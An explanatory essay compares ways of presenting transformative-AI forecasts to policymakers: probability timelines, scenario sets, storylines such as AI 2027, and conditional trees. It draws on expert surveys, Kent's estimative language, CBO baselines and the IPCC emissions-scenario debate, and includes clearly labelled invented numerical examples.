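# Telling policymakers about AI's future: probability timelines, scenarios and conditional forecasts

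## Timelines, scenarios and conditional trees

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Experts disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and governments already face decisions that depend on the answer, such as how much safety research to fund and whether to seek agreements with rival powers. Their advisers describe the future in four main formats. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated AI milestone. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, and advisers usually offer several at once. A storyline is a scenario told as a detailed sequence of events. A conditional tree is a diagram of successive forks, in which each branch has a probability that assumes the branches leading to it have happened.

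The choice of milestone matters as much as the choice of format. "Transformative AI" is too vague for anyone to judge whether a forecast came true, so forecasters pick narrower events, and their choice can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

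### One forecast written four ways

In this example, a minister asks a forecaster about one milestone, AI that can do nearly every job people now do remotely and costs no more than a person. The forecaster and all the numbers are invented.

The shortest answer is a probability by a set year. The chance of the milestone by the end of 2035 is 50%.

The forecaster could instead send a set of scenarios without probabilities. In one, companies and countries race, and the milestone is reached in the early 2030s. In another, the leading AI powers agree to slow down, inspectors verify that everyone complies, and the milestone is not reached until the 2040s. In a third, current methods might stop producing progress, and countries sign no agreement because they don't need one.

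A storyline would read more like this:

> In the spring of 2031 a company in California puts two hundred thousand copies of its newest model to work on designing the next one. Its Chinese rival is four months behind, and neither government wants to stop first. A senator calls for a pause in June and loses the vote. By winter the big insurers and law firms have stopped hiring, and in February a bank in Frankfurt closes the last floor of its back office.

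The tree has a single fork, on whether the verified international slowdown happens.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of the milestone by 2035 on that branch | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Verified slowdown | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

By the law of total probability, the overall chance of the event is the chance of each branch multiplied by the chance of the event on that branch, summed over all the branches.

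P(milestone) = P(no slowdown) × P(milestone | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(milestone | slowdown) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

The vertical bar means "given". The 60% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, each the probability of an event given that another event happens. The 50% is an unconditional forecast, which averages over every possible policy and circumstance.

People's overall probability for an event often doesn't match the one implied by their own conditional forecasts. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes an expert who starts by giving an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the first event would be if the related event did or didn't happen. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance. Molly considers the mismatch informative because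 thinking about the related event has changed the expert's mind.

*Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute working paper by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), uses a slightly different notation. It defines the tree as a simplified Bayesian network (a diagram of events and the probabilistic links between them), in which each link has a factor showing how much more or less likely one event makes the next. In its example, someone known to be vaccinated is half as likely to be infected as someone whose vaccination status is unknown, and learning that the person has been near the disease multiplies the chance of infection by 3.5. In the same notation, a slowdown multiplies the invented forecaster's 50% by 0.2, and the absence of a slowdown multiplies it by 1.2.

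The word "scenario" is more confusing, because two communities use it for different things. *The definition and purpose of scenarios* (2007), from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a scenario as "a plausible description of how the future might develop", built on consistent assumptions about the driving forces. It distinguishes scenarios from probabilistic studies and from studies that look for the most likely outcome, which some authors also call scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, fits the IPCC's definition. It offers policymakers five futures, from a new AI winter (a long stall in progress) to an intelligence explosion, so that they can stress-test policies against all of them. The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is instead a month-by-month storyline written with the stated goal of predictive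 accuracy.

### What a reader cannot recover

A minister who is told only that a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached cannot tell whether policy would change that chance. A forecaster would report 50% if they thought the chance was the same with or without a slowdown. They would also report 50% if they thought a slowdown was as likely as not, and that the milestone had a 90% chance without one and a 10% chance with one. These two views justify very different amounts of diplomacy.

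The minister can use the tree to calculate how a policy would change the forecast. The two branches differ by 50 points, so every ten points of extra probability on a slowdown lower the overall probability of the milestone by five points. A diplomatic push that raised the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 60% would lower the chance of the milestone from 50% to 30%. Sarma and colleagues criticize forecasts in general for leaving out this kind of information. They write that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would shift that chance, and they think this is part of why officials have made so little use of forecasts.

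The storyline shows readers how events could unfold but not how likely they are. On the forecaster's own numbers, the broad path it follows, no slowdown and an early arrival, has a 48% chance. But the story also commits to details such as a Californian leader, a four-month gap and a failed Senate vote. If there are five such details, each with a 70% chance given everything before it, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.48 × 0.7⁵, or about 8%. The minister couldn't tell from the storyline whether the figure was 8% or 0.08%.

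Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely. The team tried to be as plausible as it could at the level of detail it had chosen. That seems a fair description of scenario writing, but readers still need a second document to learn how probable the scenario is.

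The scenario set also leaves out probabilities, in this case on purpose. Three scenarios presented side by side look equally likely, even though the forecaster never said they were.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The most likely date is a poor summary of what a scenario writer believes, even though a scenario needs a date and that one is the natural choice. Suppose another forecaster gives these chances that a milestone will arrive in each coming year.

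| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 38% |
| 3 | 15% | 53% |
| 4 | 12% | 65% |
| Later, or never | 35% | |

The modal year, the single most likely one for the milestone, is year one. The median year, by which the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, is year three. A story set in year one is therefore set two years before its author's median, and the author thinks it 80% likely that the milestone will not arrive that year.

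The chance that the milestone arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before, rises from 20% in year one to 22.5% (18/80), then about 24%, then about 26%. The early peak therefore does not mean that the forecaster expects progress to slow. The unconditional chance for each year falls because earlier years have already used up part of the total probability. An early peak and a long right tail are normal for AI timelines.

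They are also easy to misread as time passes. If year one passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the most likely year becomes year two and the median moves to year four. A newspaper would report that the expert had postponed the prediction, when the expert had only ruled out year one.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in its final style, acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept the original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and "because it would be annoying to change". By January 2026, his median for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was the end of 2030. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with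 new figures that were medians or near-medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The median had moved by about two and a half years, so counting from 2027 overstated the change by roughly a year. The group, which produced the scenario, conceded that the mistake was easy to make because it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence.

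In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's probability distribution. It peaks in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord finds no single number that could sum this up. Nearly everyone would take "4 years" to mean "between 3 and 5 years", but Kokotajlo puts 10% on the next year alone and 10% on more than 25 years. These estimates also go out of date quickly, and can move in either direction. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for a narrower milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

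### Forecasts that include the reader's own choices

Averaging over policy is harmless when the reader has no influence on policy. An investor deciding where to build a warehouse wants the 50%, which accounts for how governments are likely to behave. But for a minister deciding whether to back a slowdown, the 50% already includes the forecaster's guess that ministers probably won't agree to one. The forecaster has given the minister that guess as if ministers had no control over the outcome.

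Budget forecasters have long handled this problem by holding the reader's choices fixed. *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that CBO, which serves the US Congress, projects what would happen if current laws generally stayed in place, rather than predicting how Congress will change them. CBO also regularly shows the effects of alternative policies beside that baseline. The White House budget office works in much the same way. *Current Services Estimates*, a chapter of the President's budget for 2027, states that a baseline "is not a prediction of the final outcome" of the budget process. It serves as a benchmark for proposed changes and a warning of problems that could arise if policy doesn't change.

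Projections made this way can look like bad forecasts to readers who don't know the convention. In February 2026, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 120% in 2036 under existing law. Compared with its projections a year earlier, one act of Congress had added $4.7 trillion to deficits, and higher tariffs had reduced them by $3.0 trillion. CBO had not tried to predict either change. On the invented tree, its convention would put 60% in the headline and 10% next to it. The analogy is imperfect because Congress alone writes the law that CBO holds constant, whereas an AI slowdown depends on several governments and a handful of companies, so no single reader controls which branch is taken.

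Two publications from July 2026 try to describe that fork. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a call for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario in which such a deal delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without decisive action by the two governments, it would have arrived in 2030. The group labels the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. It gives a date for each branch, but the minister would still need the probability of each.

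Publishing an averaged forecast can also make it false. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Forecasts attract money, talent and regulators, and so change what they describe. In the invented tree, suppose officials are so easily alarmed that the chance of a slowdown always equals the published probability of the milestone. If the forecaster publishes 50%, a slowdown becomes 50% likely, which makes the milestone's true probability 35%. If the forecaster publishes 35%, the true probability becomes 42.5%. Only 40% stays true once people have read it. The forecaster can look for that number, but it depends as much on how readers react as on the technology. The conditional forecasts, 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, stay the same whatever is published.

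Those two numbers give the chance of the milestone for someone who *observes* a slowdown or observes none, but the minister wants to know what would happen if governments *caused* one. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight stresses this distinction in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which argues against using conditional betting markets to make decisions. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner and richer, and trials suggest that taking the vitamin does little.

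The same could be true of the slowdown. Suppose AI progress is slow in half of all futures and fast in the other half. The milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 in the slow futures and a 90% chance in the fast ones, with or without a deal. Governments sign in 40% of the slow futures, where they give up little by slowing down, and in none of the fast ones. A slowdown then happens 20% of the time, and the milestone arrives by 2035 in 10% of the cases with a slowdown and 60% of the rest. These numbers match the forecaster's tree exactly, even though the agreement has no effect on the chance of reaching the milestone.

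So a tree can guide policy only if its author has asked whether its links are causal. McCaslin and colleagues note that the links in their trees may or may not be causal, and that they did not ask the experts they interviewed which were. That was reasonable because they were looking for warning signs, but a minister who reads the 10% as the effect of a treaty is using the tree to judge a policy.

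### The four positions

Ord and others who favour probabilities want forecasters to show the whole distribution, because a single year misleads almost everyone who hears it. Scenario planners such as CFG prefer to give officials several contrasting futures without odds, so that a policy has to cope with all of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend one detailed story with alternative endings, because concrete detail raises questions that abstract discussion hides and lets critics check the story years later. McCaslin and colleagues build trees of conditional forecasts to find the few events that would most change an informed person's mind. Sarma and colleagues combine these approaches, advising planners to use forecasts as raw material for scenarios and to build the scenarios around conditional questions.

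Much of the disagreement over these formats is factual, at least in principle. One question is whether officials read "50%" as the forecaster meant it or round it to yes or no. Another is whether a vivid story helps people think about a future or only makes it seem likelier, as experiments on anchoring (the pull of a first number or story on later judgements) might suggest. A third is whether a minister's aide who repeats "10% if there is a slowdown" to a journalist will keep the condition. The hardest question is which format leads a government to policies that do tolerably well across many futures, including ones nobody wrote down.

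## The case for publishing probabilities

The case for giving officials numbers starts with a misunderstanding from 1951, which Sherman Kent described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). American intelligence analysts had warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One said 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

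Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff rated the Bay of Pigs invasion's chances as "fair". General Gray, who had worked on the assessment, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). Officials who have to act on such a word will attach odds to it even if the writer gives none. Their guesses are unlikely to be good. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident.

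Readers also confuse how worried an expert is with how likely the expert thinks the event is. In 2005, when bird flu seemed about to spread, a survey asked public health experts and technology experts for the chance that the virus would start passing efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said about 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff (2012), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, suspects that the technology experts had noticed how concerned the public health experts were and assumed a high probability. But the public health experts expected the disease to kill about 15% of the people who caught it, so even a 10% chance was alarming. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made a similar complaint about emissions scenarios published without probabilities.

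### Describing uncertainty instead of removing it

Kent wanted analysts to choose their words better. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, think the trouble starts earlier, when analysts try to eliminate uncertainty they ought to describe. Intelligence veterans like to say that an analyst, like a baseball player, will often miss and should aim for a better batting average, but even this plea for modesty pushes analysts towards false certainty.

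Suppose an analyst in spring 2012 thinks Syria's president has a 60% chance of staying in office through the end of the year. If she must name one outcome and earns a point for being right, she will predict that he stays, which earns her 0.6 points on average. If she can instead give a probability for each outcome, and earns whatever probability she gave to the one that happened, an honest 60/40 forecast earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, less than the 0.6 she would average by claiming to be certain that he stays.

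Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, which rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. An analyst who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she says 60%, and 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40 if she says 100%. A newspaper that judges AI forecasters by whether "their year" came true rewards whoever names the most likely year, even if that year is itself unlikely.

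Friedman and Zeckhauser reviewed 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' most formal joint judgements, written between 1964 and 1994. Just over half examined a single possibility. Only 16 gave any numerical probability, even counting phrases like "close to even". One, a 1990 estimate on the Soviet crisis, gave numerical odds for more than two outcomes. It listed four scenarios for the coming year, each with a few bullet points and a rough probability.

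On this view, numbers matter because an event's significance is its likelihood multiplied by its consequences. The 2002 estimate on Iraq stated that Baghdad had continued its weapons programmes but gave no odds. Policymakers already knew how bad an Iraqi bomb would be and needed to know how likely it was. Without odds, they could keep thinking about the consequences alone. Leaving out numbers does the most harm when probabilities are small, because "remote" can mean one in a hundred or one in a million. A government that put the annual risk of Soviet attack at 1% would have planned very differently from one that put it at 0.01%. A minister weighing the risk of losing control of advanced AI faces the same ambiguity if that risk is described only as "remote".

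Friedman and Zeckhauser also want analysts to state their confidence separately from the likelihood. New evidence could greatly change a 10% estimate based on speculation but would barely change one based on reliable sources. Officials who hear "low confidence" may therefore reasonably wait for more information, but this reasoning applies poorly to AI. Toby Ord argues in the Forethought essay on broad timelines that the uncertainty probably won't resolve until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain.

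### Where AI timelines come from

Most of the numbers that reach officials come from surveys, forecasting platforms or standing panels. The largest survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), is the source of the 2047 and 2116 medians. In October 2023, the team collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, respondents gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth, lopsided curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047.

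Platforms such as Metaculus combine users' forecasts into a community forecast. Each question has written rules for settling it, and users can revise their forecasts at any time. Ord cites a chart in which the average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of the same group of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. About half the variation in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, which no single expert's range would show.

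In spring 2026 LEAP asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) headlines the 2050 date, but the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The even-odds year is therefore in the late 2050s. (The multiplication is approximate, since each figure is a median of separate answers.)

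| Forecast | Milestone | Early date | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, asked in 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | about 20% by 2039 | late 2050s |
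| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the pace of science | 10% by 2029 | 2038 |

### When the question changes the answer

The two survey rows should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know why it exists. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how hard some jobs are.

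Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. For machines that can do every task, the forecasts reached 50% after 17 years among people who named years and after 34 years among people who named probabilities.

The forecasts also depend on how analysts combine the survey answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the same 2023 answers by pooling tasks with occupations and reporting the median expert's forecast. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A minister could hear "50% by 2047" from one adviser and "20% by 2048" from another, both based on the same survey.

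This sensitivity to wording is probably the strongest practical objection to publishing timelines, and better definitions only partly answer it. People with a settled belief about the date would not move it by 69 years when asked about jobs instead of tasks, so many respondents must be forming an answer as they go. Still, the early dates for the two questions are ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the medians, and a government deciding how soon to prepare needs the early dates most.

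Defenders of probabilities can also argue that leaving out the number doesn't make the milestone any clearer. In Fischhoff's example, people know what 70% means, but many aren't sure whether a 70% chance of rain refers to the day, the area or the weather station. The confusion is about the event, so a forecast that says only "rain is likely" has the same problem.

LEAP has had a problem of this kind. In an early wave, panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the two are different. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects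 a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid". The institute rewrote the passage to match the question. The 2026 question about AGI does not have this flaw, because panellists estimate the chance that a majority will agree.

### What a good statement looks like

Ord argues for broad timelines on two grounds. Well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of them are wrong. The experts' individual distributions are also wide. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He imagines a policymaker who grasps Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution and sums it up as having no idea, since the date could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord calls that a pretty good summary, though it undersells the forecast.

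Presidential terms are a good unit for an official. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

In the online discussion of the essay, Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That sentence is easy to remember and gives a range, but Kent would have objected strongly to its wording. The glossary in the 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq, which Fischhoff reprints, uses "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event. An official trained on that glossary would think arrival before 2030 was very unlikely, though Kokotajlo puts a 28% chance on arrival during the current presidential term alone. "Probably"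 could also mislead, because "probable" covers roughly 63% to 87% in Kent's table and Ord's own probability of arrival by 2040 cannot be much above 50%.

Giving the numbers would take little more space. Ord's view amounts to a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2029, about 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038, with a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. A full statement would also define the milestone and, as Friedman and Zeckhauser advise, include a sentence on how far new evidence might shift the figures.

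Ministers given a wide distribution may pick whichever date suits them. Ord compares such a minister to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists the same habit among common mistakes.

The distribution can inform decisions. Ord thinks a new book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner. The risk of being too late therefore lowers the project's expected value by about a fifth, which is no reason to abandon it. A reader of the Forethought essay agreed that the distribution should be wide but still argued that most people should focus on short timelines. This disagreement is about where effort does the most good, and once the probabilities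 are published, a minister can take part in it without deciding when transformative AI will arrive.

### The record so far

The philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist John Maynard Keynes were among those who doubted that one-off events have probabilities (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). AI will transform the economy at most once, so nobody can use past frequencies to work out how likely it is to happen by 2038. One reply is that every event is unique in some respect, and analysts choose which similar events to compare it with. Another is that a forecaster's predictions can be checked as a group even when a single prediction can't be. When American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, whereas the foreign policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years were generally overconfident.

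That check barely exists for long-range AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But forecasts of nearer milestones have started to come due, and Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI careers and timelines, scored eighteen months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had joined LEAP and forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had been more bullish than most of the panel on both tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two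 companies passed $100 billion in July.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

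Superforecasters and the public did worst in Todd's scoring, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts. Todd attributes his own misses to two errors. His forecasts often fell between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, because in early 2025 it was unclear which would hold. He also failed to see that on many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

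Other evaluations rate forecasters more favorably. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 (40% against 40.7%) and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined 2025 forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Open Philanthropy's review of earlier Metaculus questions describes AI forecasts that beat chance but were worse than the site's average. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

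The misses in 2026 are real, but they count for less than if they were independent. Faster general progress than expected would raise test scores, revenue and mathematical performance together, so half a dozen errors in one direction may amount to one error. Long-range dates are not necessarily too late by the same factor, since the economy has so far changed about as slowly as people expected. An official could fairly conclude that forecasts of what AI can do should move slightly earlier, and that forecasts of its effect on society have hardly been tested.

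If the forecasters had written "soon" or "a serious possibility" instead of giving probabilities, nobody could measure how accurate they were. American intelligence agencies expressed their estimates in words, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) find in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy Is Feasible and Desirable* that the agencies have never systematically checked the accuracy of those estimates.

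### False precision

Kent's opponents inside the agencies, whom he called the poets, accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The 2007 glossary made a similar objection, that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Kent partly agreed with his opponents. He threw out his first table, which had eleven grades of likelihood, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The final version had five grades, each with a margin.

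Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that a number can be rough. Analysts could work in steps of five percentage points, with finer steps for small probabilities, and state their confidence alongside the number. Friedman and colleagues later tested how rounding affects accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts into categories like those that intelligence agencies recommend consistently made them less accurate. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be real, but that rounding throws away the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. The gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

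That is good evidence against replacing a careful forecaster's 15% with "unlikely". It is weaker evidence about AI timelines, because tournament questions typically settle within about a year and forecasters get regular feedback. No comparable evidence shows that a forecast of 45% by 2038 differs meaningfully from one of 50%. Exact figures might also bias the people who read them, a possibility that *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested in experiments with national security professionals.

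Kent made an exception for events that matter a great deal but whose odds the analyst has no basis for estimating. For these, he wanted analysts to write only "possible", never "seriously possible" or "distinctly possible", to signal that the reader should make contingency plans. He warned that the signal would fail if analysts used it for everything.

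## The case for several scenarios without probabilities

Kent's exception covers important events whose odds nobody has a basis for estimating. Many scenario planners think such events are typical. In their view, an adviser who puts a 35% probability on a choice that governments won't face for twenty years is guessing, and the guess does harm once officials treat it as a measurement. Climate scientists argued about this in the early 2000s over one set of scenarios.

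### Forty scenarios and no odds

Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit up to 2100. Emissions depend on population, wealth, technology and politics, and the IPCC judged them "virtually impossible" to predict accurately. For its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES, 2000), a writing team instead gathered more than 400 existing scenarios and wrote four storylines about how the world might develop. Six modelling groups then turned the storylines into 40 numerical scenarios.

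In storyline A1 the economy grows very fast, population growth stays low and poorer regions catch up with richer ones. A2 is a divided world with high population growth and more uneven technical change. B1 has the same population as A1 but moves towards services, clean technology and global solutions, while B2 relies on local solutions and grows at a moderate pace. None of the four storylines includes new climate policy. At the end of the century, annual emissions are about 30 billion tonnes of carbon in A2's main version and 5.2 billion in B1's.

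The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* uses four storylines, partly because an even number leaves no middle one for readers to mistake for the likely one. It leaves out disasters and surprises. Its summary for policymakers states that there is no "best-guess" scenario and that the scenarios have no assigned likelihoods. It recommends using scenarios from more than one family and advises against combining the population of one with the economy of another.

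### Schneider's objection

Stephen Schneider answered in *Nature* in 2001. As the IPCC (2007) later summarised his argument, decision-makers will inevitably assign probabilities if experts don't. Experts have established techniques for controlling the well-known biases in such judgements, and most officials have never heard of them, so the experts should assign the probabilities, even if only roughly. *Probabilistic scenario analysis*, a 2014 talk by the scenario modellers Detlef van Vuuren and Keywan Riahi that sets out both sides, illustrates the need with the news that an asteroid could destroy the Earth, which is impossible to assess until someone adds that the chance is one in a billion.

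Schneider was right that users would supply their own probabilities. In July 2001 a team of climate modellers quoted the refusal to assign likelihoods and, in the next sentence, assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that others did much the same, either by counting scenarios or by spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. Counting gives the most weight to whichever storyline the modellers explored most, regardless of how likely it is.

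Most analysts also used only a few of the IPCC's scenarios. The IPCC published six in 1992, and nearly everyone used one or two. SRES contained 40, of which the IPCC highlighted six, and most later studies used two or three. Choosing which scenarios to use is a judgement about which futures matter, and few of the people making it had any special knowledge of population or energy.

The SRES team was inconsistent about the relative likelihood of its scenarios. Schenk and Lensink (2007), in *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, point out that the report treats all the scenarios as "equally possible", but some of its authors elsewhere described B2 as "dynamics-as-usual". The organisers later preferred "equally sound", and denied that this meant equally likely. Schenk and Lensink wonder how policymakers were supposed to cope if the SRES team itself struggled.

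The lack of probabilities also made the scenarios harder to defend. Castles and Henderson attacked the assumption that poor countries would catch up so quickly, and *The Economist* covered the dispute. Schenk and Lensink note that income per head had never grown by more than 3% a year over any half-century, yet several SRES scenarios have regions growing faster than that for a hundred years. A team that had given such growth a 5% chance could have cited that figure, but the SRES team could only insist that the growth was plausible.

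### Choices that nobody has made yet

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, replied to Schneider in *Nature* the same year. They argued that in the natural sciences a probability is a frequency, which researchers measure by repeating an observation. Emissions in 2100 can't be observed repeatedly, and they depend on choices that people haven't made. The factors that determine emissions also depend on one another. Rapid technical change can't occur with zero economic growth, for instance, so a modeller who draws each factor separately will generate impossible combinations. Van Vuuren and Riahi put the conclusion most harshly, calling probabilities assigned in ignorance a "dismissal of uncertainty in favor of spuriously constructed expert opinion".

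The argument about frequencies would also rule out probabilities for climate sensitivity, roughly how far the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, because it has one true value and therefore no frequency. Yet Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, print a probability distribution for it and call such estimates valuable. Nakicenovic evidently accepted probabilities that express ignorance about a physical constant. The argument that factors depend on one another is a reason to model the links between them, which a careful forecaster would do anyway.

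The claim about human choice is the strong part of the case. Past data constrain climate sensitivity because physical laws will be the same in 2100 as they were in 1900, but the rules that produce emissions may change. Lempert and colleagues write that the 21st century will probably differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th, so a distribution fitted to the past is a poor basis for policy.

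*Global-Change Scenarios* replies that demographers and economists already publish probabilistic projections of population and growth, and that a forecaster who knows less can widen the range. But it concedes that the range may become too wide to be useful. It also takes seriously the objection that a scenario defined as a world of "high growth" and "high globalisation" has no clear boundary with the next one, which makes it hard to say what a probability would apply to. It suggests that developers who can't give a number write "more likely" or "roughly equal", but readers may take such words to mean different odds, as the members of Kent's board did.

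Others say that officials, who answer for the decision, should judge the likelihoods themselves. The reviewers think this works when a few well-informed users meet with the scenario developers and can challenge them. They think it fails when thousands of strangers download the results, because the developers then know more than almost any reader and withhold that knowledge by leaving out probabilities.

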